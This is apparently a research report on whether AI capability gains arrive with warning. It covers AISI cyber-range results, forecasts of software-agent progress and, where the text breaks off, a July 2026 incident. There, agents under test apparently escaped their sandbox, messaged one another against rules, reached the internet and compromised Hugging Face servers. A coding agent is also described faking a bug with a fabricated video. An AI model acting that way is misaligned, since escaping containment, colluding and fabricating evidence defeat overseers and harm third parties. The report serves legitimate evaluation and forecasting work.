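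The harmless tasks must resemble the dangerous one in whatever affects the mapping, such as whether the agent can undo mistakes, how many routes lead to the goal, and how much progress survives a failure. Similar length alone isn't enough. In Khanal and colleagues' tests, the average milestone score fell from 0.90 on short software tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, so a curve fitted to the document tasks would have predicted the software scores badly. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* also separates performance on a fixed benchmark from performance on the wider range of tasks the benchmark is supposed to represent. To learn about the wider range, evaluators have to sample tasks from it rather than run the same few tasks more times. This applies to any partial score, including counts of the steps that agents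 complete in simulated network attacks.

Each mapping also holds only for a particular computing budget and scaffold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the best models seem to be improving. Evaluators therefore need to calibrate at the largest budget a serious attacker could afford, as well as the smaller one they use for routine tests. They also need to recalibrate when a developer changes its training method, since Zhu and colleagues found that training can raise success while lowering step quality. Tests during training would show whether the mapping still holds before the model is finished.

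When even a small risk is unacceptable, testing can require a prohibitive number of runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many test runs it would take to show, with 97.5% confidence, that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task in a million attempts. If each failure erases all progress, about 1,200 runs are enough, provided they all fail. If the agent keeps its progress, the number is about 16 million.

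## What did the tests show before an AI first completed a full simulated network attack?

The closest thing to a direct test of dangerous autonomy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that an agent must break into and take over without human help. AISI has results on one such range for models from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to the leading models of mid-2026. These results cover the months before and after the first complete attack, so they show what warning there was.

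### The Last Ones

The range, which AISI named The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access, nobody defends the network, and actions that would set off an alarm in a real company carry no penalty. The builders also planted a route to the goal. AISI counts how many steps the agent completes in each run.

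AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, charts results for nine models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had ten runs each, with a limit of 10 million tokens per run. The newer models had at least five runs each, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. A run that used all 100 million tokens cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

GPT-4o stopped making progress long before it reached its token limit, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, also stalled before using its 100 million tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) think it had probably reached the limit of its ability. But they found that GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released between November 2025 and March 2026, were still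 making progress when their tokens ran out.

The table gives the results at 100 million tokens. The figure for Opus 4.5 is approximate and comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that Opus 4.5 got about as far as GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that averaged 11 steps.

| Model | Released | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
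| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 11 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models | by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Complete attacks went from none in 40 long runs by six models to three in the next ten runs. The average number of steps completed rose much more evenly, by about five from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and by six from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

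Chance may also explain part of the difference in complete attacks between Opus 4.6, which had none in ten runs, and Mythos Preview, which had three in ten. If three successes were distributed at random among those 20 runs, all three would be Mythos Preview's about 11% of the time. Opus 4.6 may therefore have been able to complete the attack occasionally. Kimi K3, which averaged only one step more than Opus 4.6, completed it once in ten runs.

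### What an observer could have forecast in February

The earlier formula for independent steps can turn the average number of steps into a rough forecast. If an agent has per-step reliability $p$ and each run ends at its first failure, then

$$\text{average steps} = \sum_{i=1}^{32} p^i, \qquad P(\text{complete attack}) = p^{32}$$

An average of 16 steps implies a $p$ of about 0.953 and a 22% chance of completing the attack. Averages of 11, 22 and 28.5 steps imply chances of 8%, 46% and 80%. The actual success rate was lower in every case. Any one of these gaps could be chance, since an agent with a 22% chance of success fails ten times in a row about 9% of the time. Together, they suggest that the later steps are harder than the earlier ones.

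In February, an observer could have drawn a line through the averages for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and projected an average of about 20 steps in April. The formula gives a 37% success rate at that level. Even if the true rate were a third of that, ten runs would have about a 73% chance of including at least one complete attack. The observer could therefore have forecast that the next leading model would probably finish the range at least once. Two points are a weak basis for a trend, but the forecast would have been right, and Mythos Preview got only two steps further than the line predicted.

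Models also improved on simpler tests. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models showed sophisticated cyber skills throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 was a notable improvement.

Outsiders had little time to use these signs. AISI published its first results from the ranges sometime between 19 February and 23 March 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the test itself gave the public two to seven weeks' notice. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, published shortly before the Mythos Preview results, did draw attention to agents' rapid progress on realistic attacks.

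### Why the time horizon gave a later date

AISI also measures time horizons on a separate set of short, self-contained hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, but it kept that figure internal until May, when it published AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

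The first complete attacks in The Last Ones came in April 2026, about 11 months earlier than even the faster doubling rate would have predicted. On AISI's tasks, Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Under Ord's half-life model, an agent that completes a 20-hour task 30% of the time has an 80% horizon of about 3.7 hours, which is 14 times as long. At 4.7 months per doubling, models would have reached that horizon about 18 months after Sonnet 4.5's release, around March 2027. At eight months per doubling, they would have reached it in spring 2028.

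Part of the error comes from starting with Sonnet 4.5, which was not the best hacking model of its time. AISI also limits these tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, while agents on The Last Ones get 40 times as many. Partial scores on the dangerous task itself predicted the date of the first full attack much better than a general trend measured under different conditions.

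The next two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were both well above the trend of doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of AISI's tasks lasting eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. AISI couldn't tell how far above the trend they were, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours. It also couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The earlier estimate was fairly stable, since leaving out any single model changed the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but it still didn't predict the results of these two models.

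### How far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend

Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the index's trend since early 2025. In June 2026, it estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. A defender who relied on the trend would have expected a model like Mythos Preview around November 2026, and so would have had about seven months less to prepare than planned.

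Epoch AI's index includes AISI's ranges, which account for some of the jump, so it does not independently confirm the results from The Last Ones. The index mostly measures exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos Preview had improved at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws at 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of computing credits for the search, so earlier models with the same budget might have found many of them. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

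Observers disagreed about whether this was a break in the trend. foxphilip, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, called it "a dangerous threshold effect". Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought the model's larger size and the time since earlier releases explained its ability, but that it had still crossed a threshold at which its cyber skills became frightening. The two views are compatible, because a model can be about as capable as expected for its size and still be the first that can finish an attack.

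### A jump between two versions of one model

AISI's first results were for an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version Anthropic saved before finishing the model. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs.

The newer version was also the first to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It succeeded in three of ten runs. The early version had got stuck in the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial equipment. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change estimates of what the best models can do, even without a new release.

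The difference between three and six successes in ten could easily be chance, but the first completions of Cooling Tower and Epoch AI's comparison of the two versions on other benchmarks suggest a real improvement. Epoch AI identifies the newer version as the one Anthropic gave to selected companies on 7 April. If so, AISI's first published results understated the abilities of the model those companies already had, and the corrected figures came at least four weeks later.

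Cooling Tower also gave outsiders less warning than The Last Ones did. AISI published no average number of steps for the newer version, and Cooling Tower has only seven steps, so it can show only a few levels of partial progress.

GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones at the end of April. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported two successes in ten runs. AISI's figure in May was three. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* shows GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos level at around 22 steps.

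By late July, four closed models, which their developers control, had completed the range. Kimi K3 then completed it too, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US government's testing centre, CAISI. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model, by 27 July. Anyone with enough computing power can run a model with published weights and remove its safeguards.

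For the owner of a poorly defended network, this second date may matter more than the first. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to a few companies, which gave defenders some extra time. But Kimi K3 was released only 100 days after Mythos Preview was announced, and about five months after the release of Opus 4.6, the best available precursor. Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten runs, but an attacker who faces no defenders can try again.

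### From no successes to all successes

AISI had reason to build harder ranges once an AI had completed The Last Ones. It spent five months on Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no planted attack route. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the Zero Energy range on every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 11 out of 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the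 range to remain unsolved for a lot longer.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs on Zero Energy, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This is the best evidence from cyber tests that success can arrive abruptly. Astra's 11 successes put its true success rate above 76%, at 95% confidence. The two models differed less on a wider set of tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that average success on CyScenarioBench, a set of attack scenarios that a model must carry out from start to finish, rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. Under the half-life model, that makes Astra's horizon 2.5 times as long as Sol's. If the gain on Zero Energy had been the same, Sol should have succeeded in at least half its runs there, rather than none.

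One possible explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked the skill to investigate the defences, and that this was its bottleneck subtask. According to AISI, the Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges.

Scores on CyScenarioBench had risen gradually. Epoch AI lists 0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 17% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29% for Mythos Preview and 37% for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Defenders could have inferred from those scores that an AI would soon complete attacks on some hard networks, but not that Zero Energy would be one of them.

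AISI had no long series of Zero Energy results to forecast from. The range was new, and AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber tests from August until about the start of October after an incident in one of them (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A range without a planted route is also harder to score by steps, because its builders don't know which steps an attack will take.

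### Do undefended ranges tell us anything about real targets?

A sceptic can reply that breaking into a network with no defenders is weak evidence of danger. AISI accepted much of this in April, when it concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study from June 2026, also warns that synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of how models perform in real use.

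Agents face no penalty for triggering alarms on The Last Ones, so their success rates there probably overstate their chances against a company with an alert security team. But attackers who can choose among many victims can look for networks that resemble the range.

Zero Energy answers part of the objection because its computers had automated protection and it followed many recommended security practices. But *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists important limits. No security team, human or AI, responded to the attack. AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI ran the models with their safeguards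 off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public could get them to do.

Tests on real systems also give some support. AISI used several leading models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, and one found a five-step attack that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data. The search cost less than £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the attack. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, although neither model solved any in the most difficult category. However, finding a weakness is easier than exploiting it without being noticed by people who are looking for intruders.

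An easy range is useful as a source of warning because agents should complete it before they can attack defended networks. They did so with The Last Ones, but the first complete attack on it came at most seven months before a model broke into Zero Energy. Building Zero Energy took five months, so most of that warning time would have passed before AISI could have had a harder test ready.

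## Did software-engineering agents arrive with warning?

The public record of AI performance is longer for ordinary programming than for simulated attacks. Researchers have tested AI models on real programming jobs since 2023, companies have sold agents for them since 2024, and any programmer can try one. These are good conditions for noticing a new ability early. If people misread the warning signs here, they could more easily misread them for abilities that few people test.

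### From 2% to nearly 80%

In October 2023, Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. A model gets a project's code and one report or request, and succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests. The best model of the time, Claude 2, solved just under 2% of the tasks, and the researchers concluded that models could handle only the simplest ones.

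In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, the first widely publicised agent product, and reported that it had solved almost 14% of a sample of the same tasks. Claude 2 had written each answer in one go, whereas Devin could run its code, read the errors and try again, so part of the gain came from the software around the model. Devin was an early agent that sometimes worked but usually failed, as Christiano's argument about slightly worse versions predicts.

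OpenAI later published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers had screened to exclude unclear and unfair ones. Models score higher on it than on the original, so the two sets of scores aren't exactly comparable. Commenters in tdo's thread put the best Verified score at about 64% in April 2025 and 75% in August. Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* describes a 24-day period starting in mid-November in which the best score reached nearly 80%. METR's 50% time horizons rose from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August to about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November.

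### What people concluded in 2025

METR published its first time-horizon chart in March 2025. Progress looked even faster when METR added OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April. The same month, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and soon surpasses people.

Some readers dismissed the trend. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argued that people who already expected very powerful AI before 2030 wanted a straight line on a graph to justify that belief. Its author added a note in 2026: "It looks like I was wrong!" In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attacked a prediction others had drawn from the chart, that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest intellectual tasks that take a person over an hour.

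Others took the trend seriously but lowered their expectations when GPT-5 came out. To match *AI 2027*, a model had to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, ten points more than GPT-5 achieved. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best models. One commenter in the same thread called this strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, and couldn't see how a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon would appear that year. That month, Greenblatt also revised his forecast towards slower progress. By April 2026, however, the best 80% horizon had reached three hours, about seven times GPT-5's.

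### The trial that pointed the other way

The best evidence against the trend came from METR itself. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet inside Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

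Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that the reduction had been 20%. Economists had forecast a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%.

Someone who read this in July 2025 could reasonably conclude that agents did not yet help experts who knew their code well. The result also made users' enthusiasm look worthless as evidence that agents helped, because the developers had slowed down without noticing.

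Becker and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion. They examined 21 features of the study that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. Many of the relevant features were specific to the setting, such as large, mature projects with strict quality standards. They warned that later models might speed up the same developers on the same work. A participant similarly argued in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that anyone who cited the result three months later would be making a mistake.

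### What the follow-up could and could not show

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Its February update (METR, 2026) covered more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results point towards a speed-up, but both intervals include no effect.

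METR considered the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took.

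The missing developers and tasks were probably those that AI helped most, so METR thought the true speed-up was larger than its figures. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and reaches about 20% to 25% under assumptions that deliberately favour a large effect. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. The participant who warned against citing it later also withheld tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

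Developers who refused paid work because they would have to do half of it without AI must value AI highly, though not necessarily for its speed. AI might make their work less tedious, or let them do jobs they would otherwise skip. In a May survey, METR (2026) therefore asked separately how much faster people worked with AI and how much more valuable their work was.

In a newer design, every participant works with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to speed up the same model fine-tuning script. It randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released about four months later. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on one task, and it measured the gain from one model to the next rather than the total benefit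 of AI.

### When programmers changed how they worked

In the seven months between the first trial's publication and the follow-up, many programmers began handing whole jobs to agents. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in early January that the models of late 2025 had improved incrementally but had crossed "an invisible capability line", after which many harder coding problems became feasible. By February, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was writing about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

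The agents were still unreliable. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the engineer Dan Luu describes asking OpenAI's agent Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named several wrong changes, then produced a video that seemed to prove one of them was the cause. Luu checked by hand and found that Codex had made the video in an artificial environment it had built to fake the bug. Codex's next answer was correct. Luu judged that Codex had still saved a lot of time, and started using agents more.

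The measured improvement that autumn was modest by comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, the failure rate fell from about 25% to 20%. The time horizon roughly doubled in three and a half months, which is close to METR's recent trend. A simple model shows how steady progress can still change people's behaviour abruptly. Let $h$ be the time a job takes by hand, $d$ the time a programmer needs to instruct an agent and check its work, and $p$ the chance that the agent succeeds. If the programmer does the job by hand whenever the agent fails, then

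$$\text{expected time} = d + (1-p)h$$

Delegating saves time only if $p$ is greater than $d/h$. Suppose the job takes 60 minutes by hand, and instructing and checking takes 25. The agent must then succeed at least 42% of the time to avoid slowing the programmer down. If it succeeds 23% of the time, the job takes an average of 71 minutes, 19% more than without it. If it succeeds 60% of the time, the average is 49 minutes, 18% less. The inputs are invented, but the results match the slowdown in METR's first trial and the speed-up among the returning developers. Developers in both trials could choose not to use AI, so for it to slow them down, they must also have overestimated $p$, as their forecasts suggest they did.

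An agent can therefore go from a waste of time to a sensible default while its ability improves at the usual pace. Benchmarks showed agents approaching this point, but nobody could predict from the scores when they would reach it, because benchmarks don't measure how long people take to check the agents' work.

### How the forecasts did

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

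| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: best SWE-bench Verified score, end of August 2025 | 85% | 75% |
| Todd: LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Todd: 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | on track in October |
| Cotra: 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | 12 hours by February |

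*AI 2027* overestimated progress on this benchmark but underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. According to Todd, events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts.

Cotra based the 24-hour forecast on the trend from 2019 to 2025, which implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent progress looked faster, but it was unclear whether that would last, so Cotra raised the estimate slightly and gave a range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, Cotra's guess had risen to over 100 hours.

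Projecting from five hours in late November 2025 to the end of 2026 gives about 19 hours with a doubling time of 207 days, about 39 with the 135 days Greenblatt had estimated in August 2025, and about 64 with the 3.6 months in METR's latest update. Greenblatt's estimate of the faster trend was published five months before Cotra's forecast, and using it would have been enough to put the central estimate near the top of Cotra's range.

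Todd made the same mistake. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the two trends. Todd had also treated equal percentage-point gains on benchmarks as equal progress. On the steep lower part of the curve, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects a model at 4% to reach 6% next will be surprised repeatedly.

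In these cases, people had a sign but discounted it, with some reason. Trends sometimes slow down, and METR's trial suggested that high scores did not translate into useful work. The same thing happened in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026. Todd had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original insight, and partly for that reason had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. But AI had already scored 40% on the FrontierMath benchmark at the end of 2025, more than Todd had forecast for the end of 2026.

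Some changes may give less warning than the doubling of horizons suggests. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a project that takes months usually splits into smaller pieces. Agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning and others doing the pieces. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project well could take two months. But if it works even for some kinds of project, a modest rise in the horizon could suddenly make very long projects possible.

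### Agents inside the AI companies

AI companies use their own agents before most other people do, so their internal records could give early warning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents' total running time had passed its researchers' total working time in June. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, even though OpenAI had temporarily shut down part of its training infrastructure in July. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output, but the figure measures running time, which can include failed work.

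Success rates are more informative. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises a second report, from November. On delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Choosing tasks better suited to agents would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same, and assigning harder tasks would lower it.

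Smaller signs pointed the same way. OpenAI's researchers posted fewer requests in a main internal channel for technical help, and one support team stopped holding sessions because agents now solved many of the problems. But in the six months before the September report, people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' judgement. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

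Measures of how much work Claude does at Anthropic vary widely depending on what they count. Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, but it estimates that Claude led only 26% of its AI research and development work in August. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. A programmer who specifies every change and has Claude write it raises the first figure but not the second. The 26% estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

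The 26% was up from under 1% in February, a sharp rise but about what the earlier arithmetic predicts. Under Ord's half-life model, raising success from 1% to 26% requires a horizon 3.4 times as long, which would take just over six months at METR's 3.6-month doubling time. The comparison is rough, because the share of work Claude leads also depends on what people choose to give it. It still shows that agents can go from a negligible role to a substantial one in half a year on a steady trend.

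Heavy use of agents doesn't prove that research is moving faster. METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but this is uncertain. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

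### Why real work gives shorter horizons

Naam uses the companies' data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do. Benchmark builders prefer tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, so they leave out many of the complications of real work. An extrapolation of METR's chart gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). When Naam compared the same models, the ratios were still 33 and 41.

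As a rough check, METR's logistic formula converts the success rates into the following horizons, assuming the typical task lasts 2.8 hours in OpenAI's first group and 5.7 hours in the second.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

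The 80% figures are extrapolated to much shorter tasks than the data cover, but the October figure is close to Naam's 12 minutes. The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, compared with nearly fourfold on METR's trend, and the 80% horizon hardly grew. This supports Naam's claim that agents are becoming dependable at real work more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

It also helps settle the argument over Marcus's 2025 critique. A year after people predicted that AI would do a reasonable job on most messy tasks longer than an hour, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Marcus was right to doubt that date, but by October the success rate had doubled.

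Naam lists three objections to the comparison. The first is that the extrapolation converts benchmark scores into METR horizons using Epoch AI's index, which may be the wrong measure. METR's own readings give a smaller gap. The three-hour 80% horizon that the best model had reached by April is about 15 times OpenAI's internal figure.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far enough ahead of OpenAI and Google to explain the gap, but this is unlikely. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 33-fold lead would take 18 months to close, yet OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network within a month. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so nobody outside the company can check.

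The remaining objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or make an improvement that nobody could make. If one task in five is impossible, agents completed about 58% and 44% of the feasible ones in October. The same formula then gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 16, and Naam's 33-fold gap shrinks to about 12-fold.

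The two measures may also assume different levels of familiarity with the work. METR times newcomers, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know its systems, a task it rates at two hours could count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. Together with impossible tasks, this difference could explain most of the gap. It wouldn't explain why OpenAI's figures grew more slowly, although a shift towards harder assignments might.

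Scores on another measure of real work have risen fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often reviewers judge an agent's work on a freelance project to be at least as good as that of the person a client paid to do it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best score of 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, and later scores of 4.2% for Opus 4.6, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Agents did poorly on messy projects at first, but their scores rose through several visible stages.

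Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that there are no data on time horizons at 95% or 99% success. But OpenAI's 46% would be more than enough for attacks that can fail without harming the attacker.

### What carries over to dangerous abilities

Software-engineering agents arrived with plenty of warning. Twenty months passed between Devin's announcement and the models that changed how programmers worked, and anyone could follow the progress in between. That progress also gave some warning of cyber attacks, which require overlapping skills. Programmers' work changed about five months before the first complete attack on The Last Ones. One case can't establish a typical interval, but it suggests that progress in programming may give months of notice of related dangers.

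Conditions were unusually favourable for early warning, however. Developers competed to publish high scores on SWE-bench and sold the resulting agents, so failures and partial successes quickly became public. A company gains no customers by showing that its model can almost hide inside a bank's network, and a criminal who finds that a model can hide there has good reason to keep it secret. AISI's results for The Last Ones cover a handful of models with about ten runs each, whereas a single SWE-bench score covers hundreds of tasks.

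Attackers may also find agents worthwhile earlier than programmers did. A programmer has to read an agent's code carefully, but an attacker usually sees at once whether a break-in has worked. Suppose launching and checking an automated attack takes a person five minutes, and a success saves 20 hours of expert work. By the delegation formula, the agent saves the attacker time if more than 0.4% of its attempts succeed, far below the 42% in the programmer's example. The threshold would be much higher for an attacker who must avoid detection.

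METR's trial suggests that measuring how much AI helps people is a risky way to test for dangerous abilities, because the results can quickly go out of date. The experiment was careful and came with an accurate warning about its limits, but it tested tools that developers were already replacing. By the time METR published the follow-up, many programmers would no longer work without AI. If a similar trial found that AI gave novices no help with a cyber attack, a government could rely on that finding for months after it had stopped being true.

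## Were the 2026 escapes from test environments preceded by smaller signs?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anyone could follow the progress of programming agents, but the signs before this incident were mostly visible only inside OpenAI.

### From the first internet access to the public statement

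OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, without the safeguards it puts on its public products. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. The agents were not allowed to use the internet or contact one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 exchanged messages anyway and about 700 took part in the attack.

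According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

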